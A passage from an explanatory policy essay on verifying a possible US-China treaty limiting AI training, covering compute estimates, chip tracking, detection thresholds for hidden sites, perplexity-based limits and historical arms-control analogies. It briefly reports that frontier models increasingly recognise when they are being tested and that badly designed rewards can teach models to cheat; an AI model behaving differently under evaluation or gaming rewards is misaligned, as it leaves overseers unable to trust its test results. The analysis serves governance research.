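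If the operator declares a training run, inspectors can check its size. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations (FLOP) as six times the number of model parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP, which falls in the range that needs permission. If the chips ran for much longer than that calculation implies, the operator would have to explain why.

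These checks cover only chips that inspectors already know about. Even if the register is accurate and the logs show no violations, there could still be a second site that nobody declared.

### Chip factories and large data centres

Hidden sites need chips, which very few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, most AI chips come from a production process that only two or three plants are likely to support, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines those plants need. Two or three firms dominate the production of the special memory AI chips use. Inspectors could follow new chips from these factories to a registered site, and the treaty would stop production wherever they could not. China's chip industry complicates this because it is growing outside the supply chain that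 Western governments know best.

Chips already sold are harder to account for. The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think others could find a site of each size. The figures in the middle column are for a 90-day run at the speed they assume.

| Chips at the site (H100s or equivalent) | FLOP possible in 90 days | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 × 10²⁶ | Easily, from its size and power use |
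| 10,000 | 8 × 10²⁵ | Probably |
| 1,000 | 8 × 10²⁴ | Unclear |
| 100 | 8 × 10²³ | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 1 × 10²³ | A challenge, even with domestic police powers |

About 130 chips could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, at a cost of about $4 million. Foreign intelligence services could be confident of finding only much larger sites. The draft relies on each government to search its own territory for smaller ones, using sales records, reporting laws and interviews with technicians. This would work well against a private company that hides chips from its government, but badly if the government helps hide them.

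The limit on further training has a larger loophole. Under the same assumptions, 16 chips, few enough to be exempt from registration, could reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Scher and colleagues suggest the technical body might have to lower the exemption to eight chips, which would double the time needed but make the search even harder.

A higher cap would be much easier to check. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 13,000 H100s, and intelligence services could probably find a site that large. A treaty that only stopped developers from going beyond the models of 2026 could therefore rely mostly on inspecting large data centres.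 But many of those Claude models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so smaller sites could still train powerful models.

Negotiators have accepted this kind of compromise before. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

### What the chips are doing

Scher and colleagues expected inspectors' task at registered sites to be fairly simple, because they would only need to tell training apart from ordinary use. In August 2025, they reasoned that customers' use of existing models mattered little because those models did not seem capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence, but that reason has since weakened.

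In 2026, the evaluation group METR spent several months investigating how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's own research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that AI abilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI that does AI research. A data centre that only runs finished models may therefore be helping to design the next model.

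The draft mentions this problem but has no detailed answer to it. Scher and colleagues write that once models can automate much of AI development, a treaty must control their use as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures. Inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, and might need to read confidential conversations to find out. AI companies already screen conversations for signs that someone is making a biological weapon. It is unclear how well this works, or whether a foreign government would accept another country's screening as proof.

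The distinction between training and use has blurred in another way. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that planned laws in the United States, Europe and China were based on the assumption that better models come from larger-scale pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. By then, companies were also improving answers by letting a model reason for longer each time someone used it. Pretraining has improved sharply since, so a limit on it would still matter, but it would not be enough on its own.

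### Trained models

Governments cannot recall a trained model once its developer has published it. The draft would let people keep using published models and restrict only large modifications. Big models still need many chips to run at scale, so chip inspections would give some control over their use, though not over use by a small group that needs only a few copies.

Inspectors could test a model directly if they had access to it, and the draft would entitle them to copies of the model from any training run that needed permission. A bad result would be useful evidence, but good results are becoming harder to trust because, as both OpenAI and Anthropic report, their models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) also finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are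 getting harder to measure.

### Research ideas

The compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, according to the research that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that now takes 13,000 chips 90 days to train would, two years from now, take about 1,400 chips for the same 90 days. Intelligence services could probably find a site with 13,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,400. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

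If this continued for long enough, ordinary home computers would become powerful enough to train dangerous models, and inspecting data centres would achieve little. Scher and colleagues therefore want the treaty to restrict research too, although they say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would cover work on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

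Nobody can count ideas, so the draft proposes monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview these people, track where they work, place auditors in the riskiest organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors might also notice a forbidden discovery if it appeared in the code of a training run that needed permission.

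Tracking and interviewing AI experts could expose a large secret programme, because hundreds of them would have to disappear from public life or lie in interviews. It would be poor at detecting a small team, because about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and millions more have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with common hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without being noticed.

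How much that gap matters depends on whether new methods come mainly from large experiments or from thought. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes slowing progress by restricting the compute that companies spend on improving AI, and treats work that needs little compute as negligible. If that is right, a government that controls the chips also controls most of the research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees that the field depends heavily on experiments, but notes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He thinks AI could find many such insights as soon as 2027, as it recently has in mathematics. In that case, the compute needed for a dangerous model could drop quickly even if inspectors had counted every chip correctly.

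Westover and Sheffield also show that the rule is hard to write. They want a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both conditions, but it would restrict safety research. They prefer a narrower definition that still errs towards counting too much. American and Chinese officials would have to agree on borderline cases while each side suspected the other of protecting its own companies.

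Tracking AI researchers could also help a government control its citizens. Scher and colleagues admit this, but argue that a few people in control of superintelligence would threaten freedom more. That argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is likely without a treaty.

### Methods that exist and methods that need development

Many of the tools for checking chips are already used at nuclear sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Governments could use the same kinds of cameras and seals in data centres without a scientific breakthrough.

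The less developed tools would use technology in place of people. For example, chips could have tamper-resistant features that report what they are doing or stop them from working without permission. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and others that features able to withstand tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions could be ready in months. Scher and colleagues saw little progress over the following year, so they counted the two to five years from late 2025, putting completion between late 2027 and late 2030. Governments would then have to get these features into chips.

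| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Registers, inspectors, cameras and seals | Available now; governments would need rules for access |
| Measuring power, heat and network traffic | Available now; gives clues, but not proof |
| Slow cables that prevent training | Possible now, but could fail if training methods change |
| Basic security features on chips | Months |
| Features that withstand a capable government | Two to five years of development |
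| Adding such features to existing chips | One to two more years, if inspectors already know where the chips are |
| Replacing chips with new secure ones | About four years, by Aarne and colleagues' estimate |
| Checking what running models are used for | No agreed method or date |

Governments could begin verifying a limit before the methods in the later rows of the table are ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many ideal methods were not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace them. The draft applies the same principle by requiring an operator to switch off a group of chips if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

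No single method has to be perfect if several can be combined. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six possible layers of verification, each a set of similar methods that could check the whole agreement by itself, including whether anyone has sent chips to an undeclared site. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a breach, three independent layers would catch it 87.5 percent of the time. Five would catch it 97 percent of the time, which is above the 94 percent needed for the very tempting case in the earlier detection formula. The calculation fails if one trick defeats several layers at once, as could happen if a government hid both the chips and the people who worked on them.

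### Access, secrecy and the veto

Inspectors with more access see more secrets, a problem Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control. The draft would protect secrets at registered sites by forbidding inspectors to remove data and by letting military data centres use automatic checks instead of admitting foreign visitors. But the technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

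Companies are cautious even with reviewers from their own country. Mowshowitz reports that METR investigated Anthropic with the company's cooperation, but the published version of the report leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR's reviewers could read the material withheld from the public. Chinese inspectors would want at least as much access, and Anthropic would have far stronger reasons to refuse them.

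Another weakness of the draft treaty is that the United States and China could each veto a surprise inspection on its own territory. Any member could request an inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to open it within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but the council would first have to approve the visit by consensus. The veto makes the treaty easier for both countries to accept, but it could leave the two most important members without a way to settle a serious accusation against each other.

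Each country would still have its own spies and satellites, and would treat a veto as suspicious. But a veto would not prove guilt, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s showed.

### The dispute over perplexity

Some AI companies want limits that would pace development instead of halting it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. Enforcing such limits requires a measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI prefers perplexity, used alongside other tests.

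Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the loss, and lower is better. Pachocki puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and those models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

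The argument for perplexity is that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, while later methods mostly bring them out. Ordinary tests also stop being useful once models score nearly full marks, whereas a model's predictions of text can keep improving. In a treaty, perplexity would also reveal progress that a compute cap would miss, such as a way to train a better model with a third of the chips.

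Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming OpenAI's openness and publishing Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but, on its own, a poor basis for a limit, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale. The OpenAI figures below come from IT之家's report on that comparison.

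| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise rose from 130 to 140 at almost the same loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have done little to slow the company during that time.

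These figures are consistent with Pachocki's claim that later training brings out abilities the model already has. But they also show that later training can bring out a great deal of ability, so a perplexity limit might not restrain developers until years after it took effect. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses reasoning methods, and suggests using other measures alongside it.

Kaplan also warns that developers would find ways to game the number, as people often do when a measure becomes a target. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree, because a developer could build a very capable model that predicts some ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case. Kaplan also worries that companies would put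 more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors who work inside the company. Developers would also wait before using a new model to build its successor.

### What the dispute means for a treaty

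Outsiders can estimate compute from buildings, power and chip sales, but they cannot measure perplexity without access to the model and a text for it to predict. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, and a rival's model might do badly on that code simply because its developer trained it on different material. The United States and China would have to agree on a test text, probably in both English and Chinese, and keep it secret from every developer, since a model can memorise a text it has seen. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score, but testers could correct for that by measuring prediction per character.

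Compute includes reinforcement learning, if the treaty counts it as the draft does, but doesn't reflect gains in efficiency. Perplexity reflects those gains only in pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning. A treaty could set the legal limit in compute, because it is the easiest for inspectors to check, and use perplexity and capability tests on approved runs to track progress and decide when to lower the limit. The draft already includes inspections of medium-sized runs, partly to detect such progress.

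A halt would need less precise measurement than OpenAI's plan, but it would require both governments to give up much more. Under a low compute cap, nobody has to decide whether GPT-4.5 or o3 is more dangerous, because both exceed the cap. If the limit is meant to rise as safeguards improve, officials must make that judgment every time, and a mistake could give one side an advantage.

Reuters found that OpenAI's proposal does not yet specify the milestone for passing the first limit or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety, without knowing whether other developers were following comparable standards. OpenAI's main American competitors are subject to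 the same courts and employ many of the same people. Washington and Beijing would have to find out whether the other was following comparable standards without either of these advantages.

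## Have simple agreements led to difficult ones before?

Governments have sometimes followed a simple agreement with a difficult one, but usually after another change, such as a scientific discovery, better monitoring or a new leader. No government has accepted a limit on AI that is subject to inspection, so forecasters have to estimate the chance of this from treaties on other subjects. Their estimates depend heavily on which treaties they pick.

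### How often do rivals limit their arms?

Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare" but do not count how many rivals achieved it, noting only that most agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

The count is generous because it includes both terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states on fairly good terms. Vaynman's definition also covers measures to reduce the danger of accidental war, so the US-Chinese incident channel might qualify. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would not qualify, because only written agreements count.

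The 225 agreements over 313 years average about 0.7 a year. At that rate, there is a 94 percent chance that some states will sign at least one by the end of 2030, but that is almost no help in predicting whether the United States and China will. The rate for a single pair of rivals is more useful. The *CBM Dataset Manual*, a guide to data on confidence-building measures, cites a list of 173 strategic rivalries since 1816. If the average rivalry lasted 40 years, that is one agreement for every 31 years of rivalry, which gives a pair a 12 percent chance of reaching one in four years. With another list in the manual, which has 290 rivalries, the chance falls to between 7 and 8 percent.

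The United States and the Soviet Union did better than that. In 46 years of rivalry, from 1945 to 1991, they signed four main agreements limiting their nuclear forces or tests, in 1963, 1972, 1987 and 1991. Two rivals that signed such agreements at the same rate would have a 30 percent chance of signing one in any four-year period. Only the missile treaties of 1987 and 1991 allowed each country's inspectors onto the other's territory, and counting those alone lowers the chance to 16 percent.

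The same estimate made in 1986 would have been based on 41 years without an inspected missile treaty. A common rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, would have given a 9 percent chance of such a treaty within the next four years. The two governments signed the first one in 1987.

AI is still developing quickly, so attempts to limit a technology before it matured are another possible comparison. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and considers the proposals to control aviation from the 1920s to the 1940s the next best analogy. Both attempts failed, so the small-sample rule gives the next attempt a 25 percent chance of success.

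Adding two successes listed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), the limits on blinding lasers and on weapons of mass destruction in space, doubles that figure. But these were narrow weapons that armies did not yet rely on and companies could not sell to the public. These cases are therefore better evidence about a rule for one use of AI than about a limit on AI development.

| Comparison | Cases | Starting estimate | Main weakness |
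|---|---|---|---|
| All arms control agreements | About 225 since 1713 | 94 percent that some states sign one by the end of 2030 | Says nothing about a particular pair |
| A typical pair of rivals | The same agreements, across 173 or 290 rivalries | 7 to 12 percent by the end of 2030 | Assumes 40 years per rivalry; one treaty can cover many rivalries |
| Main US-Soviet nuclear limits | Four in 46 years | 30 percent by the end of 2030 | An unusually successful pair |
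| US-Soviet missile treaties with inspectors | Two in 46 years | 16 percent by the end of 2030 | Both came in the last five years |
| Early limits on a broad technology | None in two attempts | 25 percent per serious attempt | Very few cases, and no time limit |
| The same, with two narrow weapons added | Two in four attempts | 50 percent per serious attempt | The successes cost states little |

The missile treaties that included inspections are the closest match for a difficult agreement on AI, so a reasonable starting estimate for the chance of one by the end of 2030 is between 9 and 16 percent. There are good reasons to go lower. The talks that led to the 1987 treaty took about seven years, with a break in the middle, and the United States and China have not begun to negotiate a limit on AI. Unlike AI, the missiles also had no customers outside the armed forces.

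### Do treaties achieve their aims?

More than 250,000 international treaties exist, so governments evidently find it easy to sign one. In 2022, a team led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada published a review of whether treaties have their intended effects. According to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. The team analysed only effects that researchers had measured, although some accounts call the review an analysis of 250,000 agreements.

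Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties in the other five fields, which included security and the environment, had no measurable effect overall. Enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body, was the only design choice that seemed to help in those fields. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

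The title of their summary overstates the evidence. Too few good studies exist to tell whether many of the treaties worked, and an average across treaties can hide one that was a great success. Governments may add penalties mainly to treaties they already intend to keep, in which case their intentions, rather than the penalties, would explain why those treaties worked. The review also left out treaties between two countries, including the American and Soviet missile treaties, which are the best comparison for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

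Arms treaties rarely impose fines. If one side cheats, the other usually stops complying too, but it has to detect the cheating first. Inspections may therefore matter a great deal between rivals, even if transparency achieves little in a treaty among 190 countries. The finding is stronger evidence against agreements that ask governments to report on themselves and attach no consequences to what they report. Most of what governments have agreed on AI is of this kind.

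Two other findings support starting small. Treaties negotiated in larger forums tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators diluted them until everyone could accept them. Effects were also larger around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that contact between governments during negotiations may do more than the legal obligations that follow. Alternatively, governments may sign when they are already about to change their policies.

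### The hotline, the test ban and missile limits

People who hope the incident channel will grow often compare it with the direct line between Washington and Moscow, which looks like a simple agreement that led to two harder ones. The two governments agreed to set up the line on 20 June 1963. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain on 5 August that year, and in 1972 they limited their long-range missiles for the first time.

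But the hotline did not open until 30 August 1963, more than three weeks after the three governments signed the test ban, so using it could not have built trust for the ban. Talks on a test ban had also been going on since 1958. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 then convinced leaders to do more to prevent nuclear war, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes. The crisis probably produced both agreements.

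By 1972, satellites could count missile silos, and the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based missiles. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind.

The clearest successor to the hotline was another simple agreement. In September 1971, eight years after the hotline was agreed, the two governments promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. On the same day, they agreed to add satellite links to the hotline. Both agreements came out of the missile talks, so in this case a difficult negotiation improved a simple agreement.

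The test ban is also the best evidence that a partial agreement can take the place of a deeper one. It ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and testing moved underground. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. A complete ban did not open for signature until 1996 and has still not taken effect. But the three governments had tried for a complete ban first and failed to agree on inspections, so the alternative in 1963 may have been no treaty.

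Inspections on Soviet and American soil began only with the missile treaty of 1987. Vaynman explains this mainly by uncertainty after political upheaval, and gives accumulated trust little role. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat sees no point in a deal. Political upheaval in the rival country can lower that estimate to nearer 50 percent, and a deal may then be worth the risk if it includes intrusive inspections. In 1987, American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Soviet advisers were trying to work out how a political scandal and a lost election had affected President Reagan.

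This would help explain why warm relations don't reliably predict arms agreements. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, notes that the superpowers signed the 1972 arms limits during a thaw but negotiated the 1987 treaty amid tension. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, deep cuts became relatively easy only after the Soviet collapse removed the main source of hostility.

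The gains did not last either. The final treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), while the hotline remains in place. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, sees no replacement for the treaty in sight.

### Ozone

Governments moved most quickly from a simple agreement to a difficult one when protecting the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, they promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but not to cut any chemical. Thirty months later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals they suspected of destroying ozone. In 1990 they decided to phase them out. The protocol eventually eliminated 98 percent of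 ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*.

Delegates at the Vienna meeting had failed to agree on cuts, but they asked for new talks on a protocol, with a target date of 1987. So when the politics changed, they had a shared forum, deadline and scientific assessment.

The politics changed quickly after the Vienna meeting. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the loss when governments signed in Montreal, but the news made delay look dangerous. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced its support for international limits. American companies already faced rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face them too. They also expected to be able to sell substitutes.

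The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join, so they could not simply take over the market. This gave states a reason to join and to comply.

A few firms make the chips for frontier AI, just as a few firms made most CFCs. But refrigerators work about as well with other coolants, while a government that caps training gives up a more capable model and has no substitute for it. The ozone case supports the idea that an early framework can speed up a deal, but it gives less reason to expect rivals to accept a limit that makes them give up an advantage.

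### Climate

Negotiators tried the same method on climate change, with much poorer results. The 1992 framework convention required countries to report their emissions and meet every year, and gave industrialised countries a loose aim of returning to their 1990 levels. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol then set those countries binding targets that averaged about 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012.

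The convention helped to produce Kyoto by supplying the annual meetings and the emissions data. The main change by 1997 was that scientists had become more confident that humans were warming the planet. The cost of cutting emissions had not fallen much, and fast-growing economies such as China had no targets. Before the negotiators finished, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any such deal, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it but withdrew in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target. Kyoto had a penalty for missing a target, but it could not stop a country from leaving.

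Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each choose its own target. Governments must submit targets and report on progress, but they have no legal duty to meet the targets. In *Rational Design in Motion*, Thompson calls flexibility the most important feature of the climate regime and examines whether uncertainty explains that flexibility. The United States has since left the agreement twice.

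The first agreement was shallow, the second was deeper but had fewer effective members, and the third was shallower than the second but included almost every country. Global emissions kept rising through all three, though they might have risen faster without the agreements. *Getting to Results* (Greenspan Bell, 2014) cites several reviews that raised fundamental doubts about the model of environmental agreement that governments had followed since 1972.

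### Biological weapons

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators separated it from the harder problem of chemical weapons to finish it sooner. The United States gave up little by signing, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

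The convention did establish a clear rule and regular conferences, where governments later agreed to exchange voluntary reports. By the time they began to negotiate a verification protocol in 1995, the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had admitted to the secret programme, which strengthened the case for inspections. But the biotechnology industry had also grown and was worried about its trade secrets, and the American government wanted to protect its research on defences against biological attack. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

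The convention still has no inspectors. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that members would not need a new treaty to extend the convention's duties to companies that make DNA to order, but that consensus would probably be difficult. Discouragingly for AI, verification became harder while governments waited, because the industry that inspectors would have to visit grew larger and more valuable.

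The chemical weapons talks that the negotiators had put off eventually produced the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which includes routine inspections of industry. The easier treaty therefore did not prevent the harder one, although 21 years passed between them.

### Starting with the difficult agreement

In 1946, the United States tried to start with a difficult agreement. A government committee proposed that an international authority control the dangerous parts of nuclear work everywhere. According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan would have relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations, added swift punishment for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first.

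Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several separate reasons, any of which might have been enough. The two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the American government had given up any hope of success. Neither side was trying very hard to reach an agreement by then, so the episode is weak evidence against beginning with a difficult one. It does show that an extreme proposal can become official policy within a year of a shock.

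Talks on the Baruch Plan dragged on until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*. In 1957, governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency with much weaker powers. The agency later became the inspector for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which almost every country without nuclear weapons promised not to build them. The agency is probably the best example of a modest institution that grew into a serious one. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the treaty did not cap their arsenals.

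Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways in which AI differs from the atomic case. Private companies lead its development, and it already has great economic value. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more weapons add little, so it can stop building them. No comparable point is visible for AI, so a government might never feel that its AI is good enough to stop.

| First step | Later step | Time between them | What else had changed |
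|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Seven weeks | Nothing new; the Cuban crisis preceded both |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Missile limits, 1972 | Nine years | Satellites; Soviet parity in missiles |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 30 months | Antarctic ozone loss; industry support |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Five years | Stronger science, but little change in costs |
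| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 18 years | Developing countries' emissions had overtaken those of rich countries |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Verification talks collapsed, 2001 | 29 years | A larger industry with more secrets |

### Do small steps build up or replace deeper ones?

The case for small steps is strongest where they created something negotiators later needed. The ozone talks already had a forum when the evidence arrived, and the nuclear agency had staff and procedures before most countries accepted its inspectors. Governments also agreed on a framework convention on tobacco in 2003, and *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* notes that they added a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which took effect in 2018. A first step need not be legally binding. According to *Towards a Workable and Effective Climate Regime*,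 the Helsinki Accords of 1975, a political declaration on security and human rights in Europe, arguably changed how states behaved more than comparable treaties did.

Contacts between officials also matter, because an official who has discussed accidents with the same counterpart for three years can ask whether a strange event was deliberate and have some idea of whether to believe the answer. During the Shenzhen summit, George Chen of The Asia Group told Ng that the two governments might begin with something fairly easy, such as farm goods, to show results and build trust.

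Sceptics reply that easy agreements do not change the reasons for racing. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts to ban or regulate weapons and concluded that success depends on a weapon's military value, how horrible people find it and whether political conditions make control feasible. A warning line does not change a weapon's military value or how horrible people find it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, goes further and calls the belief that arms control can ease tension between adversaries naive and unsupported by history.

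An easy agreement can also do harm by making voters and officials feel that someone has dealt with the problem. The test ban partly had this effect. When campaigners ask for more, a government can point to its existing channel or dialogue, and the diplomats who might have worked on a limit spend their time preparing the next meeting.

None of these cases settles the argument, because nobody can know what would have happened without the earlier small agreements, such as the hotline in the 1960s. On balance, they suggest that small agreements help governments act faster once they want a deeper deal, but rarely make them want one. Small agreements help most when they create a working body with a deadline or a source of trusted facts. Fears that they block deeper action seem exaggerated, since in most of these cases the deeper deal had already failed or had little support.

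### What the incident channel would have to build

The US-Chinese channel has little yet that later negotiators could use. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. He also expected the work to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies.

If the governments first required their own companies to disclose accidents, the channel would help them develop abilities they would also need to limit AI development. Regulators would learn what goes wrong inside laboratories, and the two sides would have to describe it in the same terms. A government that cannot make its own companies disclose an accident could hardly vouch for the size of their training runs. Without domestic disclosure, officials could still answer the line, but they would often know no more about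 an incident than what newspapers had reported.

Domestic reporting could also become a substitute for further regulation, because a company that reports every incident on time may argue that it needs no more rules, and the government that receives the reports may agree. Triolo added that the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that how long it lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. For example, the channel could end if an American laboratory's methods leaked even once.

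### Should safety talks stay apart from trade?

Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, published in The Korea Times, that the two governments should keep AI safety out of their economic bargaining. If Washington offered chips in return for safety promises, China would have a reason to ask for more than it would accept, and a tariff dispute could shut down talks on AI accidents. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technology.

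Thorbecke would aim for visibility instead of trust, so that each side knows what the other fears and how it is responding. Informal meetings could help, and Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen since 2023. Much is still unknown, since only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures Thorbecke cites from the research group Concordia AI.

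This is good advice for a warning channel, which most needs to work when the two countries are quarrelling, such as on the day the trade truce expires. It is less clearly right for a difficult agreement. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because countries outside it lost trade, and the review by Hoffman's team found that penalties were what helped. China would also probably want something in return for accepting a cap that favoured the United States, and access to chips is the obvious offer. The governments could therefore protect the channel from trade disputes now and still bring trade into a later negotiation on limits.

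### What each side should expect by 2028

If simple agreements lead to difficult ones, then by 2028 both governments should have made incident reports compulsory for their largest AI companies, published a common definition of a serious incident, and named the people who staff the channel. The channel should have stayed open through at least one bad trade dispute, and the governments should have begun discussing a harder subject, such as joint research on verification.

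If small steps replace deeper ones, the meetings will continue, but there will still be no definition, and reporting will still be voluntary in at least one of the two countries. Officials will cite the channel mainly to argue that they need no further rules.

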